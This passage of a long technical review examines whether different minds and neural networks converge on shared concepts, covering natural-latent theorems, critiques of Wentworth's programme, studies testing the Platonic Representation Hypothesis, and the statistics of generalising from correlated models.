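Two fair bits that agree 75% of the time have no exact natural latent. Seeing one bit reduces our uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to about 0.81, so they share about 0.19 bits of information. Redundancy requires f₁ and f₂ to give the same value for every pair of bits that can occur. All four pairs can occur, so f₁(0) = f₂(0) = f₁(1) = f₂(1), and A is a constant. A constant can't explain why the bits tend to agree, so it fails mediation. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the theory, gives the general rule that if every combination of observations is possible, a natural latent exists only when the parts are independent.

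Alice and Bob can explain these bits in ways that don't translate into each other. Alice thinks they are two flips of a bent coin, which lands heads either about 85.4% or about 14.6% of the time, and she considers both biases equally likely. Bob thinks the second bit is a copy of the first with a 25% chance of error. They make the same predictions, but knowing Bob's hidden variable, which is the first bit, still leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about which way Alice's coin is bent.

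More flips solve the problem. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are now two batches of flips of Alice's coin. Seeing one batch leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the coin's bias if the batch is a single flip, 0.25 bits if it is three flips and 0.02 bits if it is nine. With nine flips in each batch, the bias is very nearly a natural latent. By the theorem, any variable that Bob uses to explain all the dependence between the batches must then leave at most about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

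Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. They ask which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch predicts this almost perfectly, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The batches are independent once the coin's bias is known, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the answer.

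This coin's bias is an approximate natural latent, but in a looser sense. Either batch gives an estimate of the bias that is accurate to about three percentage points, so the two estimates will be close. But no finite number of flips can determine the bias exactly, so the exact bias fails the redundancy condition in the 2025 theorem. Rounding it helps, but the batches then share some information about the digits Alice has dropped. The earlier post used a weaker condition, that once we have seen one batch, the other should add little information about the variable. For two long batches of equal length, the second adds about half a bit, compared with the roughly four bits that batches of 1,000 share.

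In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that a variable that meets the looser condition always has a near-equivalent that meets the stricter one. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours working through its steps. In 2026, Lorell used AI models to find a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. The new proof shows that for two observations, there is always a variable whose total error under the stricter conditions is at most 1,771 times the smallest total error under the looser ones.

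Other people using AI models soon reduced the factor to 96, and one of them found that it can't be lower than about 1.95. A factor of 96 is still too large to be useful in the coin example. The bias has a total error of about one bit under the looser conditions, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees a strict variable with an error of at most 96 bits. A constant has an error of only about four bits, because that is all the information the batches share. The result becomes useful when the looser error is a tiny fraction of the information that the observations share.

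### When predictions differ slightly

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of everything they observe. No human and AI will agree exactly, and the theorem is less robust to such disagreement than to errors in mediation and redundancy. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), from the same research programme, examines what happens when two agents' predictions are only approximately the same.

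Two minds can make predictions that are close by one standard measure, yet have natural latents with almost nothing in common. For example, Alice is sure that two files of 1,000 random bits are identical, so her natural latent is the entire contents of a file. Bob thinks the files are almost certainly unrelated, but allows a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that one is a copy of the other. For him a constant is very nearly a natural latent, because he expects almost no dependence between the files. Their predictions are only 50 bits apart by this measure, which is little compared with the 2,000 bits in the two files.

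A commenter doubted that this is a defect. A single decisive experiment can contain very little information and still change how neuroscientists divide up brain activity, so perhaps concepts *should* be able to change quickly. This reasonably describes how one agent learns, but it doesn't help two agents share concepts if they haven't seen the same experiment.

Another reader noted that a more robust theorem could show that, wherever a superintelligence predicts part of the world only slightly better than we do, its concepts for that part must contain an approximate version of ours. The reply from the paper's side was that approximate agreement remains a problem, although another version of the theory, based on Solomonoff's idealised account of prediction, partly avoids it.

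*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) points out that standard image classifiers mostly agree with people about ordinary photographs, but that a small, carefully calculated change to a picture of an apple can make the network classify it as a toaster with high confidence, even though the change looks like faint noise to us. The essay concludes that the network learned a concept somewhat different from ours that happens to match ours on natural images.

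This shows that agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of a shared concept. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the person and the network make different predictions about the altered picture. The mismatch matters most when a system searches for extreme cases, as an AI might if we asked it to produce the best possible apple.

### Does the world supply the summaries?

The theorem describes what follows if a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always exist, even approximately, and that they expect to find the interesting ones by approximation. Their examples are mostly from physics and statistics, such as the temperature of a gas. Any small region of a gas in equilibrium reveals its temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motions in distant regions are practically independent. Whether trees and windows work the same way is an empirical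 question.

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's programme, turning several of his proof sketches into full proofs. They thought the general idea was plausible and important, but argued that the theorems gave little support to the programme's main claims.

One of these was the telephone theorem, named after the game in which children whisper a message down a line. It shows that any information that survives along an endless chain must be carried by quantities that each link eventually passes on almost perfectly. Wentworth had treated this as close to a proof that the information reaching distant parts of the world has a short summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorem doesn't limit the summary's length. If every child repeats the whole message perfectly, the theorem holds, but the summary is as long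 as the message. Wentworth replied that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics, and he accepted that the step to short summaries is arguably not true in general.

Soares, who reviewed the programme in the same year, had a similar complaint about a theorem that describes the mathematical form data takes when a small summary of it exists. He argued that the theorem assumed what it was supposed to show, because the existence of the summary was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

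Both reviews also criticised the use of infinite limits. Soares found that one of Wentworth's results worked only with infinitely many variables, and observed that real objects, such as windows, are finite in number. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but that noise erases this information before it could reach another galaxy. A theory about infinite distance would therefore count the speed as irrelevant. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and later said that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem largely answers the criticism, because it needs only two observations and gives an explicit bound on the error.

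Another objection still applies to the 2025 theorem. What counts as a natural latent depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance from one to the other. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

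Wentworth answered that physics determines how to divide the world into variables. On this view, causes act locally, so it makes no sense for an agent to use a variable that combines five distant patches of space. One critic was not convinced, because a centre of mass combines the positions of many particles and is still a sensible variable. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on a division.

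Some human concepts don't easily fit the definition, however we divide things up. A commenter gave the example of the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, we can't learn from any one of them that there are three objects. Yet "three" is one of the best candidates for a concept that all minds share.

### Would a learner use them?

If the world is full of natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell have two reasons to expect minds to use them, both from the same theorem. A natural latent is the *smallest* variable that explains the dependence between the observations, since every other variable that does so must determine it. A system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should therefore tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. A natural latent is also the *largest* variable that an agent can recover from each observation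 alone. A system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail should therefore tend to track it.

They present these as intuitions and have not proved them. Like Nayebi's convergence result, the argument about narrow channels applies only to agents that discard information they don't need, which training doesn't ensure. A reviewer of the research programme added that a claim about what all minds learn should involve the theory of learning. A concept may exist in the data but take too many examples or too much computation for any realistic mind to find.

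Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a related problem about how minds store concepts. The theorems measure information but ignore the work of extracting it. By that measure, a securely scrambled file contains everything in the original, even if nobody could unscramble it. Bob's variable might likewise determine Alice's even though no feasible calculation could derive hers from his. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had become the main thing he was working on. The 2025 theorem still proves that a translation exists without showing that anyone can find it.

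Soares doubts that the world determines which concepts a mind will use. He expects that a definition of "natural abstraction" loose enough to include windows will also include a great many other concepts, and that which ones a mind uses will depend on its architecture, training and goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes shared concepts to similarities between the systems that share them. For example, bats and humans live in the same physical world, but a bat has little use for the concept of red.

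A defender can reply that minds may differ in which concepts they *need* but still be able to learn the same ones. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn the concept after seeing very little snow. This weaker claim is more plausible and would still be useful to people who want to explain their concepts to an AI, though it would not guarantee that the AI already uses those concepts.

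Wentworth and Lorell support their position with several observations:

- Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word.
- Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.
- Engineers can often merge separately trained networks into one that works.

All of these fit the hypothesis, but they fit the rival explanation about as well. Babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and most of the networks learned from pictures and text that people made. Evidence that the world itself explains the shared concepts would have to come from learners with much less in common. The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's force is some evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody has shown that force is a natural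 latent of the planets' positions.

### The missing experiments

In 2021, Wentworth planned to simulate realistic physical systems, calculate which information survives at a distance, and check whether the results look like human concepts. He would then train different kinds of learner on the same simulations and look for those concepts inside the learners. He hoped this would eventually produce an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could list the natural concepts in any environment.

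Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that nobody had run a major test of a hypothesis that its own author called empirical. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. He said he used experiments to find out what was true rather than to persuade other people, and that he was still working out the details a test would need to measure.

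The 2025 paper calculates the coin example but doesn't examine any trained networks. A reader who asked about applications was told that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused, and that the plan is to finish the theory of agency first. The recent experimental evidence comes mostly from researchers who compare the internal patterns of different networks, and even in that work, EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports more complicated results than the first studies suggested. Such comparisons can show that two networks are similar, but not that what they share is a natural latent.

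A direct test would use a simulated world with a known natural latent and look for that latent in learners with different architectures and goals. The test would also need a rule for how easy the latent must be to extract. Otherwise, a network that merely stores everything it observes would pass, because the redundancy condition means the latent can be worked out from those observations.

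## Do separately trained networks form the same representations?

To compare two trained networks, researchers give both the same items and record the numbers each network produces. They then compare the relations between items, such as whether both networks put a photograph of a dog close to one of a wolf and far from one of a lorry. They don't compare the numbers directly because these almost never match, since each network starts from random settings and may use more or fewer numbers per layer.

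### From stitched networks to Plato's cave

In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another through a simple connecting layer, a technique known as *model stitching*. The combined network still worked well, even when one half had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Early layers were easier to swap than late ones, which fits much research showing that both artificial and biological vision systems begin with detectors for edges at particular angles. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues stitched networks trained with labelled pictures to networks trained without labels. They also described an "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families, in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. Dravid and colleagues then found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to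 the same patterns in many vision networks.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and proposes a bolder conclusion, that networks with different training objectives, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the reality that casts them.

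Others have stated the convergence hypothesis more strongly. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) proposes that all sufficiently capable world models of the same environment should converge to a single representation. Its experiments on one kind of visual world model gave this claim some support, with limits that depended on the model's architecture.

In the first of two main experiments, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were much more alike than the weaker ones. In the second, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of network grouped the pairs similarly. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks. Networks trained on pictures and text together matched the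 language models best, as one would expect.

They suggest three causes:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer to choose from.
- **Greater capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to form it.
- **A preference for simplicity.** Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

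The first cause resembles Nayebi's result that agents with the same tasks and minimal memories must make the same distinctions. But a shrinking set of solutions can still contain very different ones, and the second cause assumes that a single best representation exists. These causes only give reasons to expect convergence, so the main evidence for it is the measurements.

### Two ways to score similarity

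Huh and colleagues relied most on a measure of the *overlap of nearest neighbours*. For each item, a researcher lists the k items closest to it in each network and calculates the share of the k items that appear on both lists. The score is the average share over all n items. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, this is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

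*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for a standard vision network and a small language model on 1,024 of the Wikipedia pairs. That is nearly 14 times the chance level, so the two networks clearly have something in common. But the score also means that they typically agree on only one or two of the ten items closest to a given picture.

The other measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. For each network, a researcher makes a table of how similar every item is to every other, and adjusts it so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two tables, then

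CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

The numerator multiplies each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other and adds up the products. The denominator scales the score so that two identical tables get 1. The adjusted tables contain the same information as the distances between every pair of items, so CKA in effect compares all the distances at once.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose two very simple networks represent each photograph by one number:

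| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with k = 1 the overlap is a perfect 1. But network A puts the vehicles between the animals and the flowers, while network B puts the animals in the middle. Because of this difference, their CKA is only 0.25.

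### How much of the similarity is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Width can raise the score because CKA, one such measure, is above zero for two unrelated networks, by an amount that grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of values in a layer and n is the number of items. In the comparison of vision and language models, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Depth can also raise the score because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024.

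To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole search for the best match. They did this hundreds of times to find a threshold, c, that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. They then replaced each original score s with zero if it was below c, and with (s − c)/(1 − c) otherwise, so a perfect match still scores 1.

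They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each combining one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision networks. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance is low and doesn't depend on a network's width. Even among close neighbours, the distances did not match across networks.

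Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same distances between items must also have the same neighbours. They present it as a refinement rather than a refutation.

### Larger test sets and newer models

Koepke and colleagues think that even the agreement about neighbours is less impressive than it looks. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the closest match to a car may simply be another vehicle, so two networks can agree because no better match is available. With millions of pictures, the two networks can produce different but equally sensible matches. A vision network might match the car to one photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match it to a caption about the same make of car.

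They kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for neighbours in larger and larger collections:

| Neighbours compared | Overlap among 1,024 items | Overlap among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When the number of neighbours instead grew with the collection, so that it was always 1% of the items, the overlap stayed about the same. The networks therefore share broad categories but not fine detail. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the measure itself did not cause the fall.

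An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance in a collection of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance isn't enough to show that two networks have the same representation, because networks that did would agree at every level of detail.

The link with capability also depends on how finely the representations are compared. In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer matched the vision network more closely when the comparison covered each item's 10 nearest neighbours, but they did when it covered the nearest 10,000.

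Koepke and colleagues tested whether newer models continue the original trend. They evaluated 55 language models, fitted a line to those that Huh and colleagues had used, and checked whether stronger models fell on it. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' similarity scores worse than guessing their average would have. On two other tests, one of predicting text and one of common sense, the trend partly continued. The original claim was mainly about how well models predict text, so this partial success counts in its favour, although Koepke and colleagues note that recent models are close to the maximum score on such tests. The study also didn't scale up the language and vision models together. The language models' similarity scores levelled off in comparisons with four sizes of a single family of vision networks.

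To test whether captions leave too much out, Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for another set of pictures. Longer captions brought the two kinds of network closer, but the improvement stalled at 100 to 250 words. By that point, the CKA between a language model and a vision network was 83–92% of the CKA between two vision networks. On a stricter measure that ranks all the distances, the figure was only 51–58%. The researchers compare the two kinds of network to species with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. For example, a tick senses differences in heat and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds overlap only in part.

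### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to how Gröger and colleagues contrasted local with global similarity. The measures they compared also differ in whether they use distances. Neighbour overlap, the local measure, records only which items are close, while CKA, the global measure, depends on how far apart they are. If a trend survives under one measure but not the other, either difference could be responsible.

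They therefore needed a global measure that ignores distances, and chose the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example with six photographs, network A's tree runs dog–wolf–car–lorry–rose–tulip, and network B's runs car–lorry–dog–wolf–rose–tulip. The trees share three of their five links (dog–wolf, car–lorry and rose–tulip), so the overlap is 0.6.

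After the correction for chance, tree overlap generally rose with model size, just as neighbour overlap did. The two measures also ranked the 204 pairs of networks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. Once they had put both networks on a common scale, a shared link with length x in one network and y in the other counted as

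exp( −|ln(x/y)| / τ ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts as 0.91 when τ = 1, as 0.39 when τ = 0.1, and as almost nothing when τ = 0.01. This is how much of the original similarity was left:

| τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test will give lower scores, so these figures alone prove little. More importantly, the rise in scores with model size also flattened out as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

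### Do the four studies really disagree?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that much of the conflict comes from using tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if any two networks that pass the first must also pass the second. Agreement on all distances is the strongest test. It implies agreement on their order from shortest to longest, which in turn implies having the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, though neither of these implies the other. The Platonic hypothesis, taken literally, predicts that networks will pass the strongest test, but the main evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest.

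Shi and colleagues also found a weakness in the evidence from spanning trees. If no two distances are equal, the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the photograph example are nearest-neighbour links, as were about 88% of the links shared between real vision and language models. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models. This leaves little support for the claim that *global* structure converges.

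They attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together. In their own test, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. This explains the fall but doesn't remove the disagreement about fine detail, since overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting point barely fell.

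Their most consequential result concerns the correction for chance. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.30 and a chance threshold of 0.10, and a large model has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model drops from first place to second. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, even if the best match is between other layers. In some families of models this level grows so fast with size that the correction removes or reverses the trend:

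| Language models | Correlation of CKA with size, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Gröger and colleagues compared the middle or last layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. So their result doesn't rule out global convergence.

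These trends don't establish that global convergence is happening. Two of the four model families had only three sizes, and the trends depend on how researchers prepare the numbers before comparing them. With the method Huh and colleagues used, the middle layers of BLOOMZ models became more similar to vision networks as the models grew, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With another common method, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. A trend that can reverse with the preparation method is weak evidence about the measured models, let alone about every capable system.

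### Translating without a dictionary

Similarity scores are hard to interpret, so it helps to look at what the similarity makes possible. Many search engines and databases represent each text as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that translates one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models. It learns to map both sets of embeddings into a common space, where two embeddings of the same text end up at nearly the same point.

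In one test, 99% of the embeddings translated by vec2vec were closer to the correct embedding than to any of thousands of others. With two simpler methods, none were. One of these methods produced embeddings that pointed in roughly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec (1 would be a perfect match), but it ranked the correct text about 2,774th on average.

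This is strong evidence that some text models arrange texts in very similar ways, because the method used only that arrangement. It is consistent with the high overlap that Koepke and colleagues found between language models. But these models all learned from human text, and the result does not extend to pictures. Koepke and colleagues note that matching pictures with words without paired examples has worked only in restricted settings, such as sets of 100 categories.

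### Similar representations, different answers

Two networks might represent a problem in the same way but use that representation differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For 14 of the models, it compared CKA on hard problems, which at most four models solved, with CKA on easy ones, which at least ten solved. The average CKA was higher on hard problems (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830), and neighbour overlap was higher on hard problems too. This is evidence against the idea that models converge because they get reality right, since they should then be most alike on the problems they solve. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because there are few correct ways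 to do arithmetic, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

They also divided each model's layers at the point where its internal state first indicates whether it will answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Much of the drop may come from how they divided the layers, since a separate check gave 0.917 for deep layers. Similar representations also did not mean similar answers, as CKA was higher for models that gave different answers (0.951) than for models that gave the same one (0.906).

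*Untrained* models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, and of all their results this is the hardest to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their having nearly the same architecture. These scores are not corrected for chance, which could raise the CKA of wide networks considerably when a group has only 200 or so problems. But the groups of hard and easy problems were about the same size, and neighbour overlap, which is much less prone to this error, ranked hard against easy problems and trained against untrained models in the same order as CKA did.

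Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in a problem the same way but reason about it differently. They inferred the difference in reasoning from what happens in the later layers, and did not compare the steps by which models reach their answers.

### A proof for simplified networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, describe a case in which convergence is complete. They study *deep linear networks*, whose layers can only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Each of these networks sits between two fixed layers that training does not change. The output for an input x is

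M′ W_D … W₂ W₁ M x,

where the W's are the weights that training adjusts, and M and M′ are the fixed layers.

Two such networks can have different depths, widths and fixed layers. They can also receive different versions of the data, as long as each version is a reversible linear transformation of the other. According to the theorem, training makes every layer of one network match every layer of the other, apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

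This is surprising because most of the best solutions do not have matching representations. In any layer of a trained network, you can make one direction of the representation ten times longer and have the next layer divide it by ten. The network still gives exactly the same outputs, but the distances between items in that layer have changed.

The theorem depends on how the networks are trained. In *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard method, a network adjusts its weights after every small batch of examples. Ziyin and Chuang use a known approximation, in which this method minimises the error plus a small penalty on the size of the adjustments that individual examples would produce. Suppose a network has only two weights and gives the right answers whenever w₁ × w₂ = 4. The penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 17 for the weights 1 and 4 but only 8 for 2 and 2, so training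 moves the weights towards the balanced pair. In larger networks, similar balancing between layers determines the shape of every representation.

The assumed setup is far from a real language model. A linear network can learn only linear relationships, and a caption is not a reversible transformation of a picture. Ziyin and Chuang also point out that the match fails unless the network's remaining errors are unrelated to its inputs.

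Other training methods can give the opposite result even in linear networks. Shi and colleagues proved that if training moves in very small, smooth steps, two copies of a simple linear network keep differences from their random starting points, however much data they see. In their experiment with unlimited data, none of 500 pairs agreed on distances, or even on neighbours. Adding a standard penalty on large weights made such pairs agree reliably. Shi and colleagues also proved that, in another simplified model, networks with two different training objectives eventually agree on the order of all distances. But when they tested real image networks, all 64 pairs disagreed even about neighbours.

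Ziyin and Chuang's theorem is also not about capability. Under the theorem, a small network's representations match a large one's perfectly as long as the small network is wide enough for the task. They attribute this match to a cause that researchers had not previously suggested.

Stretching a layer and undoing the stretch in the next is also a counterexample to the strongest form of the hypothesis, that every sufficiently capable model *must* have the same representation. An engineer could make a similar change to practically any capable network and get one that is just as capable but has a different representation. A defender can reasonably reply that nobody trains networks this way and that the hypothesis is about the networks that training produces. That reply makes the hypothesis a claim about training methods as well as capability.

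### From agreement to reality

Networks could all form the same representation without it matching the world. Huh and colleagues link the two using an idealised world of separate events. Suppose it rains in 20% of scenes, umbrellas appear in 10%, and both occur in 8%. If rain and umbrellas were unrelated, both would occur in 2% of scenes, so they occur together four times as often as expected by chance. A certain kind of learner represents events so that the similarity between any two reflects the logarithm of this ratio. Pictures and captions of the same scenes yield the same ratios, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions end up with the same representation, apart from a rotation.

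The argument holds only if every picture and caption records its event completely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real senses don't do this. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. The experiment with long captions suggests that the problem is serious, because much of the gap between language and vision remained even when the descriptions ran to several paragraphs.

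In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the philosophers Ramidi and Scharp (2026) distinguish several claims that are easily confused. Representations can be alike without becoming more alike, or without being accurate. They can also be accurate without capturing what is fundamental in reality, which the comparison with Plato suggests they do. Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations are alike but reject the claim that they capture what is fundamental.

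In the networks' representations, the word "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, such as the words for serpent and monster, and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours too. The networks agree on how to represent dragons even though dragons don't exist. A network could also learn to use "hot" and "cold" exactly as we do without discovering anything fundamental about heat, because those words partly describe us. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in cold, and then put both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second.

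Huh and colleagues could answer that they define reality as the statistical pattern of the events that produce the data. Books about dragons are real events, and a network that learns which words occur in them has learned something true. This answer works, but it weakens the hypothesis, because a model of whatever produced the data may be mostly a model of what people choose to write about and photograph.

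Networks may share a representation that is inaccurate. Huh and colleagues point out that language models that match vision networks more closely also do better at common-sense questions and mathematics. But larger models tend to match more closely and do better on these tasks, so the match may not explain their accuracy. Networks can also agree because they share a mistake, and the models that Usama and Chang studied were most alike where most of them failed. A better test would compare a network's representation with a known structure. Vafa and colleagues did this when they looked for Newton's law in a network trained on planetary orbits, and they did not find it.

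Ramidi and Scharp prefer a more modest explanation of the agreement, from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Words that people use together, such as "mountain" and "trail", tend to refer to things they come across together, and the same things appear together in photographs. Language and vision models would then form similar representations because both learn from records of human experience. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about a mind that learned from anything else.

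## Can existing models tell us about every possible one?

Suppose researchers examine 50 capable models and find the same property in all of them. How much this tells us about models nobody has built depends on why all 50 share it. One sample of pure copper is enough to establish copper's melting point, because chemists have good reason to think every other sample will melt at the same temperature. Thousands of white swans in Europe did not establish that all swans are white, because nothing about being a swan requires white feathers, and Australia has black ones. To generalise from existing models to every possible one, we need a reason to think that capability itself produces the property, rather than something else the models have in common.

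### Fifty models or two?

In the most favourable case, the 50 models are independent random draws from a population in which a share q lacks the property. The chance that all 50 have the property is then (1 − q)⁵⁰. This is 5% when q is 5.8%, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the population lacks the property.

That would be good evidence that the property is typical of this population. But sampling can't establish that the property is necessary, because that would require there to be no exceptions. Even if a million independent models all had the property, about three in every million could still lack it.

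If the models resemble each other, the sample is worth less. Survey statisticians use a formula for this. When the average correlation between n members of a sample is ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. With 50 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50/25.5, or about two. Using that number in place of 50 raises the bound on exceptions from 6% to 78%.

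| Average correlation | Effective size of 50 models | Bound on exceptions | Bound with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 30% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 78% | 78% |

Testing more models of the same kind adds little evidence about other kinds, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models are tested. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about repeated answers from a single model.

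These figures are only illustrative. The formula describes how precisely a correlated sample estimates an average, and using it in the bound is a rough shortcut. We also can't measure the correlation for a property that all 50 models have, because the property doesn't vary among them. We have to borrow a figure from another trait, such as the models' mistakes, and hope that it is similar. Most importantly, the bound covers only the population that the models came from. If they are all transformers (the standard design for language models) trained on web text, it does not apply to anything else.

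### Shared ancestry

Francis Galton pointed out in 1889 that human societies share customs through common history, so anthropologists who compare them are not comparing independent cases. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces how biologists and linguists came to face the same difficulty, now known as Galton's problem. Twenty languages with the same feature may have inherited it from one ancestor or, as *Computational Typology* (2025) adds, picked it up from their neighbours. Researchers in all these fields first tried to solve this by choosing samples from separate families. That is harder with language models, because model families have so much in common.

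Developers train their models on many of the same web pages, encyclopedias and code, and nearly all use transformers. They also train models on other models' outputs, as Ajayi and colleagues noted. Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

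Kim and colleagues concentrated on wrong answers because any two accurate models will agree on most of the right ones. They used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

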